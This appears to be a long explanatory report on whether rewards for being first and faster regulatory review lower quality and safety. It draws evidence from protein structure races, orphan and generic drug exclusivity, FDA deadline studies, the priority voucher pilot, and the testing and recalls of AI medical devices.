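Among about 16,000 structures from universities and companies, scientists finished high-potential projects two and a half months sooner than lower-potential ones, when a project typically took 22 months. Their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the drop from 50th place to 75th in a field of 100. These times run from the X-ray experiment to the structure's deposit, so they exclude growing the crystal, which can take the longest.

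Difficulty seems to explain little of the quality gap between important proteins and others. When Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, a good predictor of difficulty, the gap shrank by only about a tenth. Among structures from the same lead scientist, high-potential ones were still about half a standard deviation worse, so the gap is not only due to careless scientists choosing glamorous projects. The difference in time, however, was no longer statistically significant in that comparison.

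#### Scientists with less reason to race

Some structures come from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They publish papers on 19 percent of their structures, compared with 83 percent for other labs, so they have less to lose if a rival publishes first.

Genomics groups and ordinary labs produced work of about the same quality on low-potential projects, but the ordinary labs did worse on high-potential ones. Hill and Stein subtracted the difference between high- and low-potential projects in the genomics groups from the same difference in the ordinary labs, to remove any hidden difficulty that affected both. By this estimate, competition made scientists finish high-potential projects more than four months sooner and lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The genomics groups' own high-potential structures were also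 somewhat worse than their low-potential ones, either because those proteins are harder or because these groups race a little too.

The genomics groups usually finished more than a year sooner than other labs, mainly because they rarely wrote papers. A regulator that looked only at completion dates would have thought these groups were the most rushed, although they were the most careful.

The evidence is less clear for projects that ended in a close race. Scientists finished these about five months sooner, but the quality was statistically indistinguishable from that of other projects. Hill and Stein argue that whether a race occurred is a poor guide to whether the scientists feared one. They therefore estimated the effect of competition indirectly, using human proteins, which attract more rivals than those of other species. In this analysis, a 3.3 percentage point rise in the chance of a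 race shortened the work by two months and lowered quality by 0.2 standard deviations. The effect is large for such a small rise, which may mean that scientists' fears grow much faster than the real risk, or that human proteins differ in some other way that affects quality.

#### Faster work, but most of the checks

Hill and Stein also ran an experiment, which avoids this problem. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with some early results. They told some, chosen at random, that another team was very probably working on it, and told the others that almost certainly nobody was. Among the 309 who responded, those with a likely rival expected to take 11 months, and those without one expected to take 17.

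The scientists also said which of six steps, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, they would complete before submitting a paper. Their average score was only 3.4 percent lower when they expected a rival, though it fell by 5 to 10 percent for repeating the main experiment or running additional ones. So they planned to take a third less time while skipping only a few of the checks. They may have intended to work longer hours, much as firms in Loury's model spend more to finish sooner, or to do each check less thoroughly, which the survey would not have measured.

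Only about one in ten scientists who received the survey completed it, and people may not like to admit they would skip a check. But a larger version, with 8,237 responses from several fields, found much the same pattern.

#### Who paid for the lower quality?

A low-quality structure may be good enough to show what a protein does, but not to design a drug that fits it. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary labs fell short of a suggested resolution standard for drug design. Fewer drugs target proteins whose best available structures are poor, but that alone doesn't prove that the poor structures held drug developers back.

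Later teams closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. They usually had to start again with a new crystal, and the first improvement took 3.1 years on average. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. This estimate of the cost of racing includes some structures that scientists would surely have redone anyway.

Structural biologists once had an informal custom for avoiding races. If a team announced that it had grown crystals of a protein, other teams usually let it finish the structure. The custom broke down as the field grew and fewer proteins remained unsolved.

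#### The cost of coming second

A prize can make people hurry even when the loser gets a share of it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, examined 1,611 races in which the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public. The losers' papers received 21 percent fewer citations and were nearly 20 percent less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, but they still got 44 percent of the two papers' combined citations.

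Losing could do lasting damage to scientists' careers. Five years later, scientists on losing teams were 6 percent less likely to be depositing structures. Their later work received 20 percent fewer citations, or 34 percent fewer if they were new to the field.

Scientists nevertheless expect much greater harm from being beaten to publication. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent saw a 27 percent chance that a rival would publish first while their own paper was awaiting publication. Data from the archive suggest the chance is 3 percent. Respondents also expected to lose 59 percent of their citations if this happened, nearly three times the actual loss. Multiplying the chance by the loss gives an expected loss of 16 percent by their estimates and 0.6 percent in the data, about 25 times less. This calculation is crude, but it suggests that a modest reward could make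 applicants hurry a good deal if they can't see how many rivals they have. Some of the companies applying to TEMPO may have been in this position when their lawyers told them they were in a race.

*Competition for priority harms the reliability of science, but reforms can help* (Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan, 2021) models scientists competing to publish first. In the model, rewards for publishing first lead scientists to run smaller studies. Faster journal decisions can make this worse, while rewarding the runner-up reduces this effect.

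### Seven years for the first rare-disease drug

The Orphan Drug Act of 1983 offers a larger prize for drugs that treat rare diseases, usually those with fewer than 200,000 patients in the United States. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection for drugs for rare diseases or conditions*, once the FDA has approved such a drug, it cannot approve another company's version for the same use for seven years. The seven years start at approval, so a company cannot secure them just by filing first.

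The FDA and the courts have disagreed about how much the winner can block. The FDA held that exclusivity covers only the use it has approved. It approved one company's version of amifampridine, a treatment for a rare neuromuscular disease, for adults and then another's for patients aged 6 to 17. But the law referred to the "same disease or condition," and in 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that exclusivity covered the whole disease and ordered the FDA to set the second approval aside.

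Congress adopted the FDA's view in February 2026. Cooley's *Better Late Than Never?* (2026) explains that the change also applies to drugs approved before then. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Getting its Fix* (2026) points out that the agency will have to review every active exclusivity to determine what it still blocks.

The narrower prize should ease the pressure to be first, because a company that is beaten to approval in adults can still win approval in children. It also gives that company a reason to run a trial in children, which it lacked under the courts' reading. But companies might split a disease into small groups of patients and start with whichever is quickest to study. Cooley expects the FDA to favor more specific labels.

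Exclusivity also does not protect the winner from a better version of its drug. The FDA can approve a clinically superior rival, meaning one that is safer or more effective or, in unusual cases, makes some other major contribution to patient care. Xywav, a narcolepsy drug, had exclusivity until July 2027, but in May 2023 the FDA approved Lumryz, which contains the same active ingredient, because patients could take it once a night instead of waking for a second dose. Xywav's maker sued and lost, as Judge Henderson (2025) explains in *Jazz Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Robert F. Kennedy Jr*. Representative Cliff Bentz has argued in a letter that the law does not allow the FDA to break exclusivity in this way.

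The exception gives the winner some reason not to launch a poor product, but it rewards a better drug rather than better evidence. Suppose two companies develop identical pills, and one tests its pill on twice as many patients. If the other company wins approval first, the more careful one may have to wait seven years because its pill is no better.

#### The race to sell human growth hormone

Doctors give human growth hormone to children who are short because their bodies produce too little of it. Genentech won approval for Protropin, a genetically engineered version, in October 1985 (Los Angeles Times, 1985). Eli Lilly followed in March 1987 with Humatrope, which has one fewer amino acid (a building block of proteins) than Protropin.

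Genentech sued the FDA in *Genentech Inc v. Bowen* for approving Humatrope during Protropin's seven years of exclusivity. An FDA official testified that Humatrope was "quite probably" clinically superior because it was less likely to provoke an immune response, according to Citeline's *Lilly's Humatrope May Be "Clinically Superior" to Protropin, FDAer Says*. The court rejected Genentech's argument that Humatrope did not deserve exclusivity because it was identical to an older hormone taken from human pituitary glands, Pink Sheet reported.

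Lilly kept its own seven years of exclusivity. A third company, Bio-Technology General, had filed in 1987, about six months after Lilly, according to BioWorld. A spokeswoman later told BioWorld that Genentech's and Lilly's exclusivity had shut the company out of the US market. Lilly's protection ended on March 8, 1994, more than six years after Bio-Technology General had filed. Pink Sheet's *Genentech Nutropin Cleared by FDA for hGH Deficiency March 8* reports that the FDA approved another Genentech growth hormone that day and that four more products were waiting.

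According to Citeline's *Can Human Growth Hormone Be Genericized?*, Genentech held 70 to 75 percent of the US growth hormone market, and Lilly never got more than 25 percent. Exclusivity probably doesn't fully explain Genentech's lead, because its marketing partner also led in other countries, where the US law did not apply.

Genentech won this race with what may have been the inferior product. The extra amino acid in the company's hormone came from its manufacturing process, and a longer trial would not have removed it, so the product's possible inferiority is not evidence that Genentech tested too little.

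#### Why are orphan drug trials smaller?

Companies often win approval for orphan drugs with less evidence than for other drugs. *Characteristics of Clinical Trials to Support Approval of Orphan vs Nonorphan Drugs for Cancer* (Kesselheim, Myers and Avorn, 2011) compared the main trials of 15 orphan and 12 other cancer drugs that the FDA approved from 2004 to 2010. In the typical orphan trial, 96 patients took the drug, compared with 290 in the other trials. Thirty percent of the orphan trials assigned patients to treatments at random, compared with 80 percent of the others.

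Small trials can easily miss a danger. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 100, a trial of 96 patients has a 38 percent chance of producing no cases. With 290 patients, the chance is 5 percent.

But the reason may be a shortage of patients to recruit rather than racing. A trial of 290 people would need about one in seven patients if 2,000 people in the country had the disease, compared with about one in 700 if 200,000 did. Many of the 2,000 will also live far from a trial hospital, be too ill to take part, or already be in another company's study. Random assignment makes recruitment harder because the trial needs a second group of patients who do not get the drug.

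The comparison by Kesselheim and colleagues can't separate a shortage of patients from racing as explanations for small trials, because orphan drugs differ from other drugs in both the number of patients and the reward for coming first. A shortage of patients would keep trials small even if a company had no competitors, while racing should make them smaller only when another company is close behind with the same drug. Researchers could therefore compare orphan drugs that had a close rival with orphan drugs that did not, for diseases of similar frequency and severity.

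A race could even worsen the shortage of patients. If two companies each need 150 people with the same rare disease, they may slow each other's recruitment and might then settle for smaller trials, even if neither wanted to cut corners.

### Generic drugs

The 180-day exclusivity for the first generic company to challenge a patent is a shorter prize. During that time, the company may compete only with the brand-name company, so it can charge more than it could after other generics arrive.

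The companies that camped outside the FDA to file first had fairly little safety testing to cut. The maker of a generic drug doesn't repeat the large trials that showed the original to be safe and effective. It must show, among other things, that its product has the same active ingredient, strength, dosage form and route of administration (such as by mouth), and that the body absorbs it in much the same way. The absorption test is often a short study in a few dozen healthy volunteers. A company in a hurry could still do careless work on the formula or the manufacturing process, but the main evidence on the ingredient's side effects already exists.

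The law also stops a company from reserving its place with an empty file. To count as substantially complete, an application must contain all the required information and be complete enough for the FDA to begin a full review. This ensures that the company has done the required studies, but not that it did them well. An absorption study may prove flawed, or the company may have to change the drug's formula.

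The 2026 law that changed orphan exclusivity may prevent some of these problems. FDA Law Blog reports that the law allows the FDA to tell a company whether its generic contains the same ingredients, in the same amounts, as the original drug. A company that learns of a mismatch can correct it before filing.

Researchers could test whether racing makes applications worse by comparing those filed on the first possible day with later ones for the same drug. They would need to know how often the FDA refused to accept an application, how many rounds of questions it asked and whether it later found manufacturing faults. Early filers might get more questions because they faced problems that nobody had solved before, like the pioneering device makers that waited longer for approval, so more questions would not prove that they had rushed.

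Once companies that applied on the same day could share first place, they no longer had to compete to be first in line that day, but a company that needed another week to finish its studies could still lose its place.

Sharing also makes the prize smaller for each company. If ten companies file on the first day and all of them start selling, each might get a tenth of the generic sales, and competition will push down the price. A company that expects many others to file that day has less reason to hurry, although it can't be sure how many will.

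### Where the chain breaks

For each contest, the table goes through the five steps by which a fast lane could lead to a harmed user. For proteins, "filing" means submitting the structure for publication, and the users are other scientists.

| Step | Protein structures | Orphan drugs | Generic drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward is worth changing plans for | Yes, and scientists overestimate it | Yes, seven years of protection | Yes, applicants camped for it |
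| Delay lowers the chance of winning | Yes, but less than scientists fear | Only if a rival has the same drug | Yes, if a company misses the first day |
| Testing is what delays filing | Partly; scientists also have to write the paper | Often, because trials can take years | Often not, because the law fixes the first filing date |
| The entry standard lets thin work through | Often | Sometimes; small trials can be enough | Incomplete files fail, but flawed studies may get in |
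| Faults reach users | Yes, until another team improves the structure | Possibly, but the role of racing is unclear | Only if the FDA's full review also misses them |

Research on protein structures comes closest to showing that prizes for finishing first lower quality, partly because scientists can trade quality for time in small amounts. They can stop improving a structure at almost any point and still publish it, whereas a generic drug company can't file an application without an absorption study.

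An AI developer may be more like the scientist, because it can nearly always run another test. If a fast lane requires only a summary of whatever tests the developer chose to run, the developer can skip the last few weeks of testing and still submit an application that looks complete.

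## Does faster official review let more unsafe products through?

Even if a developer runs every test it should, officials in a hurry may miss a danger in the data, approve too high a dose or leave a warning off the label.

Serious problems after approval are common enough to study. Downing and colleagues (2017) studied the new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. About a third later needed significant safety action, according to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of drug research. The FDA most often added a boxed warning, the most prominent warning a US drug label can carry.

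Drugs from the FDA's fast lanes seem to need more safety corrections to their labels after approval. *Speed vs safety in the FDA's new drug approvals* (Doshi, 2017) discusses a comparison in which drugs from the FDA's expedited programs had more later changes than other drugs to their boxed warnings and to the list of patients who should not take them. Fewer than 5 percent of the changes to boxed warnings described a lower risk. Most of the expedited drugs had a six-month review, but they also tended to be newer kinds of treatment for more serious diseases, and the FDA approved some of them on less evidence. Any of these differences could explain the extra label changes.

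### Approvals just before a deadline

It is better to compare drugs that the FDA approved under time pressure with drugs that it approved under the same rules without that pressure. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 made this possible. Before then, the FDA had no deadline for reviewing a drug. Under the law, companies pay fees that fund reviews, and in return the agency aims to decide nine out of ten applications on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs and 12 months for others, and after 1997 the 12-month limit was cut to ten. Missing the targets could cost the agency tens of millions of dollars in fees. But once a drug had missed its deadline, deciding on it quickly no longer helped the agency meet its target, so officials had less reason to hurry.

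Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, has led most of the research on these deadlines. *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems later.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues repeated the work over a longer period in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012). They first tracked the timing of 1,034 approvals between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. Approvals showed no such peak before the deadlines existed.

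They then followed 337 drugs that the FDA approved from 1993 to 2007, comparing those approved in the last two months before a deadline with all the others. The odds of a new boxed warning were 3.3 times as high for the last-minute group, and the odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.9 times as high. The last-minute drugs also led to more safety alerts. For illustration, if 10 percent of the other drugs later received a boxed warning, odds 3.3 times as high would mean that about 27 percent of the last-minute drugs received one too. Withdrawals are rare, so the 6.9 figure probably depends on a small number of drugs.

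One objection is that difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them are still undecided when the deadline arrives. The 2012 study adjusted for the disease, the drug's priority status, the number of existing treatments and the company's experience. It also compared the last-minute drugs with drugs approved at the same point in their reviews before the 1992 law, and got similar results. This second check is limited because reviews took about two years on average in 1992, so approval after 11 months was fast then but ordinary later.

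FDA officials Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple disputed the 2008 paper's finding in a reply in the same journal, and Nardinelli and Lanthier co-wrote another paper on the question in 2017. Economists who support Carpenter's general conclusion still cite both publications as evidence that the original result may not be robust. The agency's staff have an interest in defending its record, but they also know its approval data well. The 2012 study doesn't settle the dispute because it has the same lead author as the 2008 paper.

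If the effect is real, reviewers may be running out of time for the final parts of a review. The 2012 study, which used records of the FDA's advisory committees, suggests that deadlines cut short discussions about labels and how to manage a drug's known risks. If so, with more time the FDA might have approved many of the same drugs, but with better instructions for using them.

### The December rush

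Officials also hurry when no rule requires it. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, examined 3,312 US drug applications approved since 1980 and 4,871 approvals in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea. December accounted for 15 percent of approvals in the United States and 21 percent elsewhere, compared with about 8.5 percent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month and in the week before major holidays, Thanksgiving in the United States and Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

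Cohen and colleagues think this pattern arises because officials like to finish pending work before a break or a new year. The FDA's official deadlines can't explain it, because they run from the date of each application. Its annual statistics can't explain it either, because they cover a year ending in September.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved in other months. The estimate was similar in the United States and the European Union, though with full controls the US estimate fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The gap was wider in years when the agencies approved a larger share of their drugs in December. An increase of nine percentage points in that share was associated with about 10 percent more reports for each December drug.

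Counts of reports can mislead because a popular drug will produce more reports than a dangerous drug that few people take. Cohen and colleagues found that the US results held when they adjusted for the size of each drug's market. Drugs approved in December were also no more novel than others in chemical structure or biological target.

#### Did companies take advantage?

A company that expected careless reviews in December might save its most doubtful drug for then. It would file a standard application in February or a priority application in June. Quick review could therefore affect developers' behavior even without a race for a slot.

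Cohen and colleagues used the filing dates of US drugs approved after 1998 to check whether companies were exploiting the December rush of approvals. Drugs whose reviews were due to end in December had no more adverse effects than others, and may have had slightly fewer. Only the drugs that officials actually approved in December had more. Companies therefore do not seem to have been exploiting the rush. But a drug's approval date is hard to predict months ahead, whereas a company in a fast lane would know in advance that its review will be short.

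#### How much harm?

Cohen and colleagues roughly estimate that the December rush causes at least 1,400 deaths a year in the United States and the European Union. Regulators there approved an average of 77 drugs each December, and a drug approved in another month had about 1,200 reports of adverse effects. Twenty percent more reports for each of the 77 drugs would add about 18,500 reports, and 7.6 percent of US reports involve a death. Under other assumptions, the estimate rises to 9,000 deaths.

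These figures should be treated with a good deal of caution because anyone can report that a patient died after taking a drug, and some of those patients would have died of their disease anyway. The estimate also leaves out people who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the rush does more harm than good. If regulators are normally too cautious, loosening the standard somewhat could help patients, but there is no good reason to do so only in December.

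### Fast reviews without more reported harm

Another study, *Do faster food and drug administration drug reviews adversely affect patient safety?* (Grabowski and Wang, 2008), found no detectable link between the length of the FDA's review and reports of serious harm, after adjusting for use, novelty and several other factors. Grabowski and Wang looked at new drugs that reached the US market between 1992 and 2002, and counted reports of deaths, hospitalizations and other serious harm in the year of launch and the two years after it.

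One reason to adjust comparisons of fast and slow reviews is that the FDA knowingly accepts more risk when a drug could do a lot of good. It approved the breast cancer drug Herceptin in less than five months, with a boxed warning that it increases the risk of heart failure. In an unadjusted comparison, that risk would count against the quick review, even though officials had found and disclosed it.

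Grabowski and Wang found more reports of serious adverse reactions for novel drugs and for drugs that had spent less time on sale abroad before reaching the United States. The FDA can learn from other countries' experience with a drug only if it approves the drug after they do. By becoming one of the fastest regulators, it gave up some of this information. Checking its reviews for mistakes wouldn't reveal this kind of effect.

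Studies using this approach have reached different conclusions. Grabowski and Wang cite earlier work by Olson that linked the shorter reviews of 1990–1995 to more serious reactions. *Faster new drug review is linked to more adverse drug reactions*, a summary published by AHRQ, a US agency for health research, describes a later study that also found a link. The results seem to depend on the drugs included and the adjustments made, so review length could still have a modest effect in either direction.

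### More help from the regulator

The FDA's breakthrough therapy designation, which Congress created in 2012, gives companies more staff attention rather than a shorter deadline. To qualify, a drug for a serious condition needs early evidence that it could be much better than existing treatments. Senior officials then advise the company on its remaining trials, including which patients to recruit and which results to measure, but the drug must still meet the same standard for approval.

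Chandra, Kao and colleagues (2022) studied 396 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2006 through 2018, including 60 with the breakthrough designation, in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation*. Breakthrough drugs are unusual, so comparing them directly with other drugs would be unfair. For each drug from after the program began, the researchers looked for a similar one from before. They then measured how much development times changed between the earlier matches and the breakthrough drugs, and subtracted the same change for ordinary drugs.

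The designation shortened the time from the start of Phase III trials to the application by 23 percent. A second method gave a reduction of 356 days, at a time when the average drug took about four years. In a later study by Stern (2024), which used comparison drugs picked by FDA experts, the designation shortened the time from a company's meeting with the agency after Phase II to approval by 30 percent.

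After adjusting for priority review and other factors, Chandra and colleagues found that breakthrough designation did not shorten the FDA's own review. The designation suggests that officials can save a company a lot of time before it files by telling it what they want, but it is not evidence that they can safely review an application faster. Less experienced companies gained the most in Phase III, which fits Stern's earlier finding that published guidelines shorten the wait for makers of new devices.

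#### How strong is the safety result?

Breakthrough drugs had more reported adverse effects in total, but more people took them. Chandra and colleagues found no significant increase per user during the first two to six months on the market. They chose this short period because the FDA often approves a second use for a drug after about half a year, and reports from the second use would then be mixed with those from the first.

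A few months is too short to find many of the problems that matter. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites research in which only half of all new boxed warnings appeared within seven years. The study could also rule out only increases in reports of more than 20 percent a month. Cohen and colleagues' December effect was about 20 percent, so the study could have missed an effect of that size.

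Some of the time saved may have come from simpler trials. Phase III trials of drugs with the designation were 16 percentage points less likely to assign patients to treatments at random and 45 points less likely to be double-blind, meaning neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug. The trials were not noticeably smaller. A simpler design can be reasonable if, for example, a drug shrinks tumors that almost never shrink on their own. But without a comparison group, it is harder to tell whether the drug or the disease caused a heart attack.

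Congress gave the FDA no extra money for the program. Chandra and colleagues say senior officials took time for it from work such as generic drugs, manufacturing problems and post-approval studies, rather than from other new drugs. If that work suffered, the harm would fall on people using products the study didn't cover.

### Less work or less waiting?

The two groups of studies mostly measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Carpenter's research concerns drugs that officials approved shortly before the review deadline, while Grabowski and Wang's concerns the total length of the review. A review can be short without any last-minute rush, as when officials have ten months to review a simple application but need only four.

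A review can get shorter because officials do less work or because the application spends less time waiting. Suppose a drug application needs 1,200 hours of work. Three reviewers who each spend 40 hours a week on it can finish in ten weeks. If the review normally takes ten months, the application spends most of that time waiting while they work on other drugs. Moving it to the front of the line could cut the review to ten weeks with the same hours of scrutiny.

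A two-month limit leaves the same three reviewers about 1,040 hours. They would have to skip 160 hours of work, put in overtime or get help from a fourth colleague. (Real reviews are less tidy, since some time goes on waiting for the company to answer questions, and a fourth reviewer needs time to learn the file.)

The 1992 law set review deadlines, but its fees also paid for more reviewers. The staff of the FDA's drug center grew from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005. Average review times fell from 24.2 months in 1992 to 14.2 in 2002, and one analysis attributed about two-thirds of the fall to the law. Grabowski and Wang point out that extra staff could offset the added risk from the deadlines. Both sides could then be right, if faster review did not make approved drugs less safe overall but the drugs that officials rushed through just before a deadline had more safety problems.

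The December results support this explanation, because the officials seem to have done worst when they had the most to finish. The number of reviewers in a fast lane may therefore matter as much as the number of months they have for each review. A lane that admits more applicants than its reviewers can handle will put those reviewers under the same pressure as a deadline does.

### The national priority voucher

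The FDA tested a much shorter review in its Commissioner's National Priority Voucher pilot, promising decisions in one to two months. Then-commissioner Marty Makary announced the pilot in June 2025. Unlike the vouchers that companies can sell, each of these vouchers applies to one product and stays with the company that received it.

The FDA awarded the vouchers according to national priorities, and filing first did not earn a company a place. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* page, a product had to serve at least one of five:

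- responding to a public health crisis
- offering an innovative breakthrough treatment
- meeting a large unmet medical need
- moving drug manufacturing to the United States
- making treatment more affordable

The last two have nothing to do with how well a company has tested its drug. A company could improve its chances by building a factory or lowering a price, and neither requires it to file early or skip a trial. In December 2025, by contrast, the FDA awarded one voucher on its own initiative because of strong Phase III results. Awarding a voucher for that reason rewards a company for finishing a good trial.

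Companies with a voucher got more contact with officials and could submit parts of an application as they became ready. The FDA's ordinary review team studied the evidence and made a recommendation, which a council of senior officials and specialists then discussed with the team. The FDA center responsible for the product made the final decision.

#### From first awards to a reported halt

The FDA originally said it would select at most five products. It awarded nine vouchers on October 16, 2025, and eventually awarded 22 in all. The last awards the agency lists went to three companies in April 2026, days after an executive order on psychedelic treatments. Those awards covered psilocybin for two forms of depression and methylone for post-traumatic stress disorder.

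The first approval came on December 9, 2025, for a product meant to strengthen domestic manufacturing of antibiotics. By May 8, 2026, the FDA had approved seven products under the program. Makary left the agency that month, and the program began to change. Kate Rawson of the publisher Prevision Policy said at the DIA Global Annual Meeting in June that the agency had disbanded the council and dropped "Commissioner's" from the program's name (Eglovitch, 2026, *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*).

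On November 12, Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the pilot (summarized in McGovern, 2026, *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program*). The agency had awarded no vouchers since Makary left. One source said its leaders had told companies that they could still apply but that their applications would not move forward. A spokesperson for the health department, which oversees the FDA, denied that the pilot was over and said the agency was using comments from a public hearing to refine it. Both accounts could be true if the program still formally exists but is not accepting new companies.

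By then the FDA had approved 12 of the 22 products. McGovern reports that nine others remained in the program, which leaves one unaccounted for. Career scientists were again setting the timetable for those nine.

#### Was two months enough?

Peter Stein, who ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs from 2018 to 2025, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers." Stein argued that companies spend seven to 12 years developing a drug, so the agency can reasonably take some months to check it, and two months are not enough for a thorough review. He also objected that the pilot set reviewers, whose job is to be careful, against a commissioner urging them to hurry. The final discussion involved senior people who might know little about developing or reviewing drugs.

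Stein lost his job in the Trump administration's staff cuts and now works as a consultant, so he is not a neutral observer. But he doesn't oppose fast review in general. At the same conference, he praised the FDA's real-time oncology review, in which companies submit cancer trial data as they become available, but warned that the method would not suit every disease.

Critics also suspected favoritism in the pilot, asking whether companies got vouchers for meeting President Trump's demands, such as lower drug prices. At the public hearing on June 4, companies and other groups proposed improvements and several observers criticized the pilot, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders offer suggestions for improving FDA’s CNPV program*.

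The FDA replies that the legal standards for approval are the same with or without a voucher, that its review teams reach their own conclusions, and that the time savings come from better communication and an earlier start. This fairly describes what the rules allow, but it doesn't show that reviewers had enough time, since officials can apply the same standard with more or less care.

Starting earlier probably saved some time without doing harm. Rawson said that companies liked the removal of "dead space" between the end of a trial and the application. The FDA approved several drugs at least eight months sooner. But at least one drug may not have needed the pilot. The FDA approved daraxonrasib, a pancreatic cancer drug that the council never vetted, on a timetable typical of breakthrough cancer drugs under its existing procedures.

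#### Delays and safety so far

Not every voucher led to a quick decision. Only three of the awards on the FDA's list date from 2026, and the FDA hasn't yet approved any of those three drugs. So at least six of the nine products still in the program in November had probably held vouchers for more than ten months. Some of the companies may not have finished their applications, in which case the FDA was not late. Reviewers may also have found a problem and taken the time to examine it, which would be a good sign for safety.

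It is much too early to say whether the approved drugs are safe, because even the first approval was less than a year old on December 5, 2026. We can also learn little from the first four products about how well officials can assess a new drug in two months, because none was a new molecular entity, a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved before. One was a higher dose of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug that doctors already knew well. The FDA approved the first new molecular entity, the weight-loss pill orforglipron, in April 2026.

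Twelve drugs will never be enough to detect a moderate effect. If a third of them eventually need serious safety action, as in Downing and colleagues' study, there will be four cases. If the quick reviews raised that number by a fifth, they would add less than one case, which no analysis could distinguish from chance.

Researchers could learn more from the reviews themselves by checking how many questions the reviewers asked, whether any of them objected to an approval, and what the FDA told companies whose drugs it turned down. That last check may be getting harder, because Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*, reports that the agency seems to have stopped publishing the letters explaining why it won't approve a drug.

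## How well is medical AI tested before it reaches patients?

Medical software is the main field where AI developers already need a regulator's permission to sell. In the United States, most developers get that permission without showing that their product improves patients' health, because the usual route depends on how closely a new device resembles an older one.

### Clearance by similarity

Most AI medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. The FDA can ask for clinical data, but the company does not generally have to try the device on patients first. According to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 668 of the 691 AI devices that the FDA had listed through 2023 came this way.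 Another 20 used the De Novo route, in which the maker of a new kind of device has to show that it is safe and effective without relying on a predicate. Only three went through premarket approval, the strictest route.

A predicate device may itself have been cleared because it resembled an older one. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that gaps in the evidence carry over from one device to the next, so a new product's clearance can depend on several earlier products that nobody tested rigorously.

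Most companies still do some testing. In a study reported by RAPS (2025), 505 of 903 AI devices (56 percent) had a clinical performance study available when the FDA cleared them. These studies usually use past data. For example, a company might run its software on a few hundred stored scans and compare the results with what doctors concluded at the time. This can show whether the software finds tumors in old scans, but not whether doctors will use its output well or whether patients will live longer. Only six of the 691 devices reported a randomized trial.

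Devices cleared through the "special" 510(k), a quicker version of the 510(k) route for certain changes to a company's own device, seem to have had less testing. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, four of the seven special 510(k) devices had no clinical testing, compared with 12 of the 61 that had a conventional review. But a small change to a tested product may not need a new study, and seven devices are too few to conclude much from.

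### Recalls of AI devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of the devices (6.3 percent) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. The most common cause was a diagnostic or measurement error, which led to 109 of the recalls.

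About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for 510(k) devices in general. The figure is somewhat inflated because many of the devices were too new to have had a recall in their third or fourth year. But an analysis that allows for this still finds that first recalls were most common in the first year, when 3.4 percent of devices had one, compared with about 1.6 percent in each of the next two years and 0.9 percent in each of the two after that. One would expect this pattern if ordinary use quickly exposed faults that the company's tests had missed.

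The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical validation. If 4 percent of validated devices had a recall, for example, about 10 percent of the others would. But a more demanding kind of study made no visible difference. Recalled devices averaged 2.0 recalls if the company had run a prospective trial, 1.9 if it had only used old data, and 3.4 if it had reported neither.

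*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren and Caiani, 2026) also found more recalls among devices with missing information on clinical studies. Its estimates suggest that devices people used incorrectly were also more likely to be recalled, although the margin of error was wide. Running software on stored scans would not reveal mistakes in how people use it.

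Tinglong Dai, one of Lee's co-authors, told MedTech Dive that the "vast majority" of recalled devices had not undergone clinical trials. The same is true of AI devices in general, so this alone is little evidence of what causes recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm the study's numbers.

#### Why do public companies have more recalls?

Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices but had 92 percent of the recalls. After adjusting for validation, medical specialty and clearance period, Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 5.9 times as high for public companies' devices. Among recalled devices, 40 percent of those from private companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78 percent of those from established public companies and 97 percent of those from smaller public ones.

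Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pressing public companies to launch faster, and they call for more research. This is plausible, but so are other explanations. A large public company may sell scanners with AI built in, and it might have to recall them for mechanical faults. It probably also has more units in use, which makes faults easier to find, and a more formal procedure for reporting them. A start-up that sells only software may be able to fix a fault with an update, and the study left out updates that companies had not labeled as recalls.

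### Three devices out of 1,357

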